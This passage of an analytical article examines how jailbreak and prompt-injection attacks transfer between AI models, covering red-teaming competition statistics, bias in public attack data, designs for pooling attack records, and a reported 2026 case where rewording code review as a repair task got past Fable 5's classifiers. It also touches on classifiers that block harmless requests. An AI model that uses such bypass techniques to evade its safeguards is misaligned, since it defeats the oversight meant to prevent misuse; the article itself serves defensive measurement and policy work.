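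These attacks may also transfer well because participants could develop an attack on an easy model and then adapt it for a hard one, so the attack had already worked on a weaker model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the transfer rates. The sample from Opus 4.5 is also small, with only 44 attacks. At that size, a measured rate of 44% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 59%, and the interval should be wider if several of the attacks are variations on one idea.

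Such variations were common. One participant produced the largest group of near-identical attacks, a set of 63 that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity. The matrix therefore reflects the habits of a few skilled people more than the number of attempts suggests.

Chance also affected the replays, because the researchers ran each attack only once per model. An attack often failed when replayed, even on the model it had originally worked on. The repeat success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models and similar for some of the weakest models, but lower for others. This makes the repeat rate a fairer benchmark for transfer rates than 100%. For example, an attack that works 50% of the time on its source model and 44% of the time on another is nearly as effective on the second model.

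The repeats also affect the averages. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the collection, succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those must have been repeats of the 44 attacks originally found on it, so attacks found on other models succeeded against it at most 1.7% of the time.

The matrix covers models without their filters, because the organisers asked companies to switch them off. FAR.AI tested the services as the companies offer them to developers, including any filters. The transfer rates from the competition may therefore be higher than those between the systems people use, except where neither company's system has filters.

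After the competition, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Only the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, received the complete data. The organisers also published 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they had failed on every closed model. This was a sensible precaution, but anyone using these attacks to estimate transfer from Qwen to closed models would get a rate of zero.

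### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports each model's results on 17 tests, including resistance to prompt injection and to jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. The competitions supply attacks for the tests, and the company keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data. iAfrica reports that prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

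Allowing 15 attacks raises such figures considerably. In Gray Swan's November competition, 11.4% of single attempts on the same Nemotron model succeeded. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 84%. The competition was a different test, so the two figures need not match.

The formula for the overlap applies here too, if the percentages are shares of the same test cases. It barely limits the possible overlap for Argon and Carbon, which could have failed on nearly the same cases or on entirely different ones. Nemotron and Kimi failed so often that both must have failed on at least 59% of the cases. But a case counts as a failure if any of the 15 attacks works, and different attacks may have worked on the two models, so the 59% is not a measure of how often an attack transfers.

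Gray Swan is in a good position to calculate real transfer rates for current models, because it knows which model each attack originally succeeded against and can replay it on new ones. It also regularly collects new attacks. Its November competition drew 4,508 participants and 157,308 successful attacks, after a relaunch that offered $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, but the partnership does not seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor, since Nvidia's model had the worst prompt injection result.

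### What public tests can replace

Unlike companies' own records, public tests show which attacks from the same collection failed on each system, and they judge success on every system by one standard. An outside tester can measure what share of a collection works on both A and B without seeing either company's logs. The matrix from the prompt injection competition covers far more pairs of systems than any one company could study using attacks on its own systems.

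The answer holds only for the attacks in FAR.AI's collection, which leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Including those attacks can change how systems compare. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapts, and concluded that the two kinds of test measure overlapping but distinct properties. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate on Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73% when attackers could adapt. On Anthropic's models it rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. Switching on reasoning roughly halved the rate for one version of Grok, so a setting can affect the rate more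 than the choice of company does.

Despite the zeros for Claude and GPT in FAR.AI's test, Gleave thinks a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in a matter of weeks. He also says attacks optimised on open models now transfer less well to commercial ones, because companies' training methods have diverged. Instead, he says, attackers now search for an attack directly on the target.

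Transfer is harder to define for an attack of this kind. The attacker's next message depends on the last reply, so there is no fixed text to replay, and a tester has to run the same procedure on both systems and compare the results. Simpler attacks raise a similar problem. FAR.AI's researchers expected copies of public prompts to work poorly, because companies patch the exact wording, so they rewrote most of the prompts they collected. They think the underlying mechanism transfers, rather than the wording. A tester who replays exact text will therefore underestimate the danger from an attacker who is willing to rewrite it.

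Outside testers also see only part of a company's defences. FAR.AI could tell when a service rejected a request before the model answered, but not whether the company would later have closed the account. A real attacker who sent thousands of strange requests about nerve agents might not keep the account for long. Gleave considers account bans weak at present, because resellers make it easy to get another account. Only the companies can check how often a ban stops an attack that got past the filters.

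The biggest gap in public tests is that they cannot show which attacks people really use, how often they use them, or whether they try another company's system after a refusal. Participants in the prompt injection competition saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger, which real attackers rarely do. They also earned money for breaking as many models as possible, which gave them a reason to reuse an attack on other models. Somebody who wants help with a crime may stop at the first system that gives it. The companies' records contain the missing facts, but when a person moves between systems, each company records only part of what they did.

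## How pooled data would change estimates of transferability

Even a very large collection of companies' records can give a badly wrong transfer rate. The rate's accuracy depends largely on how the attacks got into the collection and whether anyone tried them on the other systems.

### Public attacks are a biased sample

Suppose 1,000 attacks work on system A and 300 of them also work on system B. The true transfer rate is then 30%. People publish only some of these attacks, and they are much more likely to publish the ones that work on both systems.

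| | Work on A and B | Work on A only | Total | Share that work on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Public attacks | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Reporting rate | 13.3% | 1.4% | 5% | |

Anyone who tests the 50 public attacks on B will conclude that 80% of attacks transfer. This estimate suffers from selection bias because an attack's chance of becoming public depends on whether it transfers. Such bias seems likely in practice, since a jailbreak that works against several companies is more newsworthy than one that works against a single company. Collecting more public attacks doesn't help, because five hundred selected in the same way would still give an estimate of 80%, and testers would be more confident in it.

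If the reporting rates are known, the correction is simple. Each public attack stands for all the similar attacks that stayed private, so one divides each count by its reporting rate. The 40 attacks become 40 / 0.133 = 300, the 10 become 10 / 0.0143 = 700, and the estimate returns to 30%. In general, if p is the share of public attacks that work on B, and r₁ and r₀ are the reporting rates for attacks that do and don't work on B, then

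T(A→B) = (p / r₁) / (p / r₁ + (1 − p) / r₀)

The transfer rate estimate depends only on the ratio of the two rates, which is about 9.3 here. Even a rough figure for that ratio helps a lot. If we knew only that attacks working on both systems were between 5 and 15 times as likely to become public as attacks working on just one, we could put the transfer rate between 21% and 44%.

The corrected figure is less precise than the raw one, though, because each of the 10 public attacks that fail on B now counts as 70 attacks. If 7 or 13 such attacks had become public by chance, which would not be unusual, the estimate would have been 38% or 25%. Weighting also can't account for attacks that had no chance of becoming public, such as those a company's own testers find and keep secret.

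To learn the reporting rates, company A could draw a random sample of successful attacks from its logs, have someone test them on company B's systems, and check which were already public. But that sample would also give the transfer rate without any correction. With 200 attacks, the estimate would usually be within about six percentage points of the true rate. The reporting rates would be useful mainly for older collections or for companies that don't take part.

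Company logs also have a selection bias, because each company's logs contain only the attacks that people tried on its system and that the company noticed. An attack that got past every filter without raising an alarm may be missing.

### Small samples and borrowing from other pairs

Many pairs of systems will have little attack data, especially soon after a release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three of ten attacks from A worked on a new system. The observed rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 61%.

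A host with data on other pairs can narrow this range. The usual method is partial pooling, which pulls each pair's estimate towards the average of the others, and pulls harder when the pair has little data of its own. Say that transfer rates between the other pairs average 20% and vary roughly as a Beta(2, 8) distribution. A beta distribution describes uncertainty about a rate, and this one carries as much weight as ten earlier trials with two successes and eight failures. Adding the three new successes and seven new failures gives

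Beta(2 + 3, 8 + 7) = Beta(5, 15), with a mean of 5 / 20 = 25%

| Information used | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The ten attacks only | 33% | 11% to 61% |
| The other pairs only | 20% | 3% to 48% |
| Both | 25% | 9% to 46% |

(The first mean is 33% rather than 30% because it starts from a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely and counts as one success and one failure.)

Pooling narrows the interval modestly, from 50 percentage points to 37. This gain disappears as data accumulate. If 300 of 1,000 attacks had transferred, including the other pairs would change the estimate only from 30% to 29.9%.

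How much the estimate for one pair should borrow from the other pairs depends on how much those pairs differ from one another. If their rates were all very close to 20%, a prior such as Beta(20, 80) would be more suitable, and the same ten attacks would move the estimate only to 21%. A host with data on 30 pairs can estimate which prior is right, but a company that knows about only one or two pairs can't.

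Borrowing from other pairs gives a misleading estimate when the new pair is unlike them. Suppose the new system is a fine-tuned copy of A, the true transfer rate is 80%, and eight of the ten attacks work. The same Beta(2, 8) prior pulls the estimate down to 50%, with an interval from 29% to 71%, which excludes the true rate. The method can therefore do the most harm when transfer is highest and a warning is most urgent.

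An estimate for one pair of systems should use data only from comparable pairs. Systems descended from the same model should probably form a separate group. Direction matters too, because attacks in the Gray Swan competition transferred easily from robust models to weak ones and rarely the other way. High similarity between two models is a reason to assume a high transfer rate, but Angell and colleagues also found high transfer between some dissimilar models, so it isn't safe to assume a low rate for a dissimilar pair.

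Both calculations also assume ten separate attacks, and are too confident if some of the ten are variations on one trick.

### Whether systems fail together

In a third invented example, 10% of attacks succeed against each of four systems. Each company sees the same 10% in its own records whether or not the same attacks tend to succeed across systems, but the two cases have very different consequences.

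| Chance that an attack breaks | Independent failures | Fully correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system | 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4% | 10% |
| All four systems | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% | 10% |

The chance that at least one system is broken matters when an attacker can use any of them. A government needs this figure to judge whether criminals can get help with a weapon, and a company needs it to decide whether holding back its own release would prevent much harm. The chance is lower when the systems' failures are correlated, but trying more attacks raises it whether failures are correlated or independent. An attacker with ten unrelated attacks has a 98.5% chance of breaking at least one of the four systems if failures are independent, and a 65% chance if they are fully correlated.

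The chance that one attack breaks all four systems matters to anyone who uses them as backups for one another. A bank might have one company's model check the work of another's, or plan to switch suppliers when an attack appears. A bank that assumes failures are independent would expect one attack in 10,000 to break all four, but the figure is one in ten if failures are fully correlated. High transfer therefore makes the backups less reliable, but it also leaves fewer openings for an attacker who needs to break only one system.

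Real systems lie between these extremes, and a transfer matrix does not determine exactly where. Here are two invented sets of results for 1,000 attacks.

| Number of attacks that break | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All four systems | 40 | 0 |
| Exactly three | 0 | 80 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 240 | 160 |
| At least one | 280 | 240 |

If the attacks in each row are spread evenly over the systems, then in both sets 100 attacks succeed against each system and 40 succeed against both systems in any pair, so all 12 transfer rates are 40%. But one set contains 40 attacks that break every system, and the other contains none. A host therefore has to keep the result of each attack on every system, not just the totals for each pair.

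### The minimum record

These examples imply a fairly short list of what a host would need to know about each attack.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The attack, or a description good enough to repeat it | Nobody can try it on another system otherwise |
| System version and active safeguards | A rate holds only for the configuration tested |
| Attempts as well as successes | One success in 100 tries is different from 100 in 100 |
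| Failures on other systems | Without them every attack seems to transfer |
| Judging rule | Two companies may mean different things by success |
| Date | Either system may have changed since |
| How somebody found it | This is needed to correct for selection |

Of the data companies could share, they are least likely to have records of attacks that failed on other systems. Blank entries should not be counted as failures. If 40 attacks worked on system B, 60 failed and another 100 were never tried on it, the transfer rate among the tested attacks is 40%, but a host that counts blanks as failures will report 20%.

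The judging rule has to include the number of answers the tester sampled and the settings used. Angell and colleagues point out that evaluators often sample a single answer and don't report the settings, and that some versions of GPT-4 gave varying answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

"How somebody found it" should include whether the attack came from company testers, real users or a public post. Ideally it would also include whether the finder had already tried the attack elsewhere, since attacks carried over from B to A would inflate T(A→B).

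### Three ways to share

The most direct way to pool data is to exchange the attacks themselves. Each company can run the attacks the others share on its own system with all filters switched on, see which layer stopped each one, and train its filters on those that got through. This is the fastest way to repair a weakness. But every member then holds working attacks on its rivals' systems, and some of the prompts may contain users' personal details. The results also stay with the company that ran the test, which has little reason to tell anyone if most of the attacks a rival shared work on its own system.

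Companies could exchange fingerprints instead, short codes that let others recognise a prompt without reading it. Antivirus makers have long done this with malicious files. The difficulty with prompts is that attackers reword them. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a fingerprint from Microsoft that is meant to survive rewording. The software first replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders. An embedding model then turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, 768 of them in the main noise tests. The software keeps only the sign of each number, as a 1 or a 0, and flips some of these bits at random. Each bit stays the same with probability

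p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where a smaller α means more noise and more privacy. At α = 2, about 92 of the 768 bits flip. Other services compare the fingerprint with those of prompts in their own logs, count any that differ in few enough bits as a match, and report back only the number of matches.

Gill and colleagues tested this on attacks that GPT-4o had paraphrased. The system found 95% of the paraphrases, and 92% of its matches were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for an older method called SimHash. The test was fairly easy, because the pairs that should not match were unrelated harmless prompts. In large logs of mostly ordinary conversations, accuracy was 79.2%, about 93% of what the full, unprotected embeddings achieved. Increasing privacy reduces accuracy further. At α = 0.25, the fingerprints were almost random and the F1 score fell to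 0.65.

The privacy protection also seems weaker than it first looks. The privacy setting limits what each bit reveals, but each fingerprint has hundreds of bits. Anyone with the same software can guess a prompt, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the shared one. A correct guess would differ in about 92 bits, while a random fingerprint would differ in about 384. This may be acceptable between services inside one company, the system's intended use, but rival companies would have more reason to worry.

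A more basic problem for estimating transfer is that a match shows that similar prompts reached both systems, but not whether they worked. It would help if the companies agreed to report how many of the matching prompts succeeded. Even then, the absence of a match may just mean that nobody has tried the attack on the other system yet. Since the fingerprint represents the meaning of the whole prompt, it may also miss a jailbreak reused for a different forbidden request.

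In the remaining design, member companies send their attacks to a neutral, independent tester, which runs every attack on every member's system. It returns only the transfer matrix, so members never see one another's attacks. The tester does all the testing in the same week, judges every result by the same rule, and routinely records failures as well as successes.

A neutral tester has weaknesses too. It would hold working attacks on every member's system, which would make it an attractive target for theft. It would also depend on members to give it the same filters the public gets and to choose attacks fairly. A company could make itself look good by sending only attacks it has already blocked, so the tester should ask for random samples from the logs. The matrix could also leak information if the tester updated it after every submission. A member could send in one attack, see the total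 go from 40 out of 200 to 41 out of 201, and learn that the attack works on a rival. Releasing results in batches would make this much harder.

| Design | Who sees the attacks | What members learn | Main problem for estimating transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange attacks | Every member | Which attacks work on their own system | Different judging rules, and results that members keep private |
| Exchange fingerprints | Only the company that recorded them | How many similar prompts others have logged | A match doesn't show that the attack worked |
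| Neutral tester | The tester | Transfer rates for all pairs | Depends on which attacks members send |

The neutral tester looks clearly best for measurement, because no other design reliably produces data on attacks that fail. The tester should also publish how many attacks broke all the systems, for the reason illustrated by the two sets of results above, and tell each company privately which attacks broke its own systems. This process would be too slow for urgent warnings, so companies would still need a way to send a dangerous attack directly to the people who can fix the vulnerability.

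### Evidence from software security

The best-developed example of pooling in computer security is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. It estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a known software flaw in the next 30 days, so that organisations can decide what to repair first. FIRST, an international association of security teams, hosts it and publishes new scores daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or code. In this respect it resembles a tester that returns only the matrix.

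*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. Four organisations (Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise) contributed records from sensors that detect attempted attacks around the world. The researchers joined these records by CVE number, the public identifier for each known flaw. The combined data contained 6.4 million observations of a flaw under attack on a given day, covering 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws.

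The model also uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, the product's maker and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. It is built with XGBoost, a method that adds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The model's score on its main performance measure, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.429 for the second version to 0.779 for the third. At the best threshold for each version, the share of flagged flaws that attackers went on to target rose from 45.5% to 78.5%, and the share of targeted flaws that the model had flagged rose from 44.8% to 67.8%.

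This is good evidence that pooled data can support useful predictions, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from pooling. The third version had more data sources, new features and better tuning, and Jacobs and colleagues did not separate the effects of these changes. The test also counts a flaw as exploited only if the contributors' sensors detected an attack, which gives an advantage to a model trained on data from those sensors.

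Later data support pooling more directly. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), half of all exploited flaws were never seen by more than about one in 4,600 of the organisations in the data. A single organisation's records would miss nearly all of these flaws. Even the pooled data lacked about a third of the flaws that the US government lists as known to have been exploited.

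By then EPSS had eight data partners, but they may not all have been independent sources. The security company F5 Labs, one of the eight, says its raw data come from Efflux, another of the partners. This does little harm in EPSS, which records only whether anyone saw an attack on a given day, but a host that counted attacks on AI systems could count the same one twice.

Pooled models also need regular retraining. *Supporting EPSS*, by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, cites the third version's decline over two years as a reason. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, against 0.514 for the fourth. (The 0.779 came from an older test, so the figures don't mean that the model has got worse.) AI systems change faster than most software, so a transfer matrix would probably become outdated sooner.

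Secrecy also has drawbacks. An analyst at CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, criticised the second version for its opaque development and governance and problems with the origin of its data. A host that publishes only a matrix should expect the same complaint, and could answer part of it by letting an outside auditor repeat some of the tests.

### How little threat feeds overlap

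Studies of threat feeds, the lists of suspicious addresses and files that security companies sell or give away, show that companies can see very different threats. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malicious files. Among addresses that scan the internet for weak computers, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password-guessing attacks and over 97% for the other four categories.

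The overlap measure has the same form as a transfer rate, the share of feed A's entries that also appear in feed B, and it is just as asymmetric. One small feed had 93% of its entries in a much larger one, but those shared entries work out to under 2% of the larger feed.

Li and colleagues also compared the scanning feeds with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses where almost any visitor is suspicious. The telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanners in three months, and all the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them. Pooling the feeds therefore covers many more scanners than any single feed does, but still only a small fraction of them. That fraction may not be representative, which is the problem of selection again.

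*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found little overlap between two leading paid threat intelligence services, even for 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for these groups appeared in both services, depending on the type of indicator. Across the full feeds, 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators appeared in the second's, and 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's. When both services listed the same indicator, the slower one listed it about a month after the other on average, though this figure is based on only 44 cases.

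Part of the low overlap could come from errors. Li and colleagues found that 33 of the 47 address feeds contained at least one address that could not have received internet traffic when it was listed. Comparison is also harder because the two paid services had their own names for the same attackers, and Bouwman and colleagues could match only about 30% of the indicators to a common list.

Pooling may add most when a threat is new. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied a large community that shared data during the Covid-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems covered 58.4% of the internet domains on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to Covid-19. If the same is true of AI, shared records would be most valuable in the first weeks after a new kind of attack appears.

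### Where the comparison breaks down

None of this evidence measures transfer. A software flaw belongs to a particular product, and every unpatched copy has it. EPSS predicts whether attackers will try to use the flaw, and Jacobs and colleagues count any attempt, even against a computer that doesn't have it. An overlap between two threat feeds shows that two observers encountered the same attacker, but the attack may not have succeeded both times.

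It would also be hard to number jailbreaks the way CVE numbers identify software flaws, because anyone can reword a jailbreak. CVE numbers let EPSS combine records from companies that never speak to each other, and *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper on the first version, explains that other flaws were left out of the model because they lacked a common identifier. A host of pooled jailbreak data would have to decide whether 63 near-identical prompts are one attack or 63, and the transfer rate could depend heavily on the answer.

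Contributing would also be more awkward for AI companies than it is for EPSS's partners, who report attacks on flaws that are already public, mostly in other companies' products. AI companies would be reporting failures of their own safeguards, some of them not yet repaired. Taking the names off the matrix would hide very little, because there would be only a handful of members.

The 2019 paper warns that publishing predictions could lead attackers to choose flaws that defenders are less likely to watch. A public transfer matrix might be worse, since attackers could use it to find the best weak system to practise on before attacking a strong one. The matrix might have to be shared only with members and regulators, which would leave fewer people able to check it.

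Attacks on AI systems are easier to study than attacks on the internet in one respect, because a tester can rerun a jailbreak on every system and record what happens. Nobody can rerun last year's internet attacks to see what the sensors missed. Estimating how jailbreaks transfer therefore requires far fewer records than EPSS does. If six companies each supplied a random sample of 200 successful attacks, and a tester collected ten answers to each attack from each of the six systems, including the one it came from, the test would require 72,000 answers. That is far fewer than Angell and colleagues scored in their study of open models.

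## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating scales that followed

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models because of one reported jailbreak. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could already do what its own model had done under the jailbreak. No neutral body was in place to check this claim, so Anthropic ran the comparison itself and published the full results after the government had decided.

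### From release to suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, so the company gave it to only a few trusted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange, blocked requests that could help with hacking. Anthropic also set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin.

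Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a member of Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

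A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

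Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

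### Conflicting accounts of the jailbreak

The most detailed public description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, to whom Anthropic showed it. She runs Luta Security, helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (an older Anthropic model) to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity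 weaknesses* (2026) quotes her as saying that the report discussed no new flaws in real code.

Moussouris considers this normal defensive work. She wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She has been only partly right, since the new classifier blocks the technique but also hinders ordinary programmers. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Although it sounds worse, such code can be nearly the same as a script for testing a fix, because one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop.

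She says Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises what he posted on 13 June. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Sacks rejected Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly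 be minor.

On the day of the directive, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

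The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw a threat to national security. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source on the administration's side who says Anthropic first responded that this was "not a real issue".

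The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a concern that China could gain access to Mythos and copy it. The White House told Axios it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. Because other concerns may have contributed to the directive, the case is poor evidence of how severe a jailbreak has to be before the government acts.

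### Transfer of a technique and availability of a capability

Anthropic's defence depended on a comparison with other systems. One could compare whether the technique also works on them, or whether the capability it unlocks is available elsewhere by any method.

Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also tried to reproduce the one exploit demonstration with five of its own models, two from OpenAI and one from Moonshot. All eight succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* describes as much smaller.

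None of this measures whether the technique transfers between systems. A transfer test needs a second system that refuses a plain request to find the flaws, because otherwise the technique has no refusal to bypass. In Moussouris's account of the Amazon report, only Fable 5 refused.

The two answers can differ widely. Suppose system A refuses all of 100 requests to review code, but answers every one when it is reworded as a repair job. System B refuses only 10 of the plain requests. It answers 95 of the reworded ones, the 90 it would have answered anyway and 5 of the 10 it had refused. The technique seems to transfer 95% of the time, but it works on only half of the requests B had refused. The other 90 answers are evidence about the availability of this help from B, not about whether the technique transfers.

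The two questions can have any combination of answers, and each combination calls for a different response.

| | Other systems already provide the capability | No other system provides it |
|---|---|---|
| The technique gets past other systems' safeguards | Attackers gain little from this output, but several companies share a weakness and should check what else it unlocks | The company with the strongest model has an urgent problem, and the others will have one when their models catch up |
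| The technique works on one system only | One company has a gap to close, without much hurry | One company has an urgent problem, and a warning to the others would do little good |

If Anthropic is right, the Fable 5 case belongs in the first column, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't show which row. A rival with equally strict classifiers would have wanted to know, because the same rewording might have gotten past its classifiers too.

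Anthropic also had a strong financial interest in the result. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, and Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to the company. The post about the comparison doesn't give the prompts or the number of attempts, so "could identify" might mean anything from finding the flaw every time to finding it once in fifty tries. Some of the flaws were also already public, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them, which would make them look better at finding flaws than they are.

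Anthropic's position on the flaws in the Amazon report has some independent support. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the letter named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's latest Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi as able to review code in a similar way. By the account of Moussouris, who also signed, the other signatories had not read the Amazon report, so they could vouch for what these models generally do, but not for the particular flaws. Anthropic is probably right about those flaws, since reviewing code is an everyday use of such models.

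It is much less clear that this answers the government's concern. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it matters little that weaker models can find the same easy flaws, because the technique might also unlock abilities that only Mythos has. Testing this would require using the technique on code whose flaws no other model can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. That judgement, as Anthropic reports it, is about the safeguards as a whole and does not show how far this technique could have gone.

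The fix is odd given Anthropic's own results. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which those results showed can find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. A user who triggers the classifier may therefore get much the same help. This is reasonable if the safeguards are meant to protect only what is unique to Mythos, but then blocking the technique did little for security here, and its main benefit may have been to end the dispute.

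One practical advantage of an availability test is that nobody has to reveal the jailbreak. The tester needs only the task (here, a set of flawed programs) and access to the other models. For a transfer test, someone has to give the tester the working technique.

### Anthropic's severity scale

When the directive came, companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, even though President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security ten days earlier. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It had worked on the scale with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, welcomes the scale as a first structure for judging such problems. Amazon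 sells access to Fable 5 through AWS, so by then it had its own reasons to want an orderly process.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it. Output that mixes good answers with many false ones scores lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell them apart.
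- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

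The sum sets a minimum level, which the company can raise if, for instance, the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or no quick fix exists. A jailbreak that scores 0 on capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad or easy it is.

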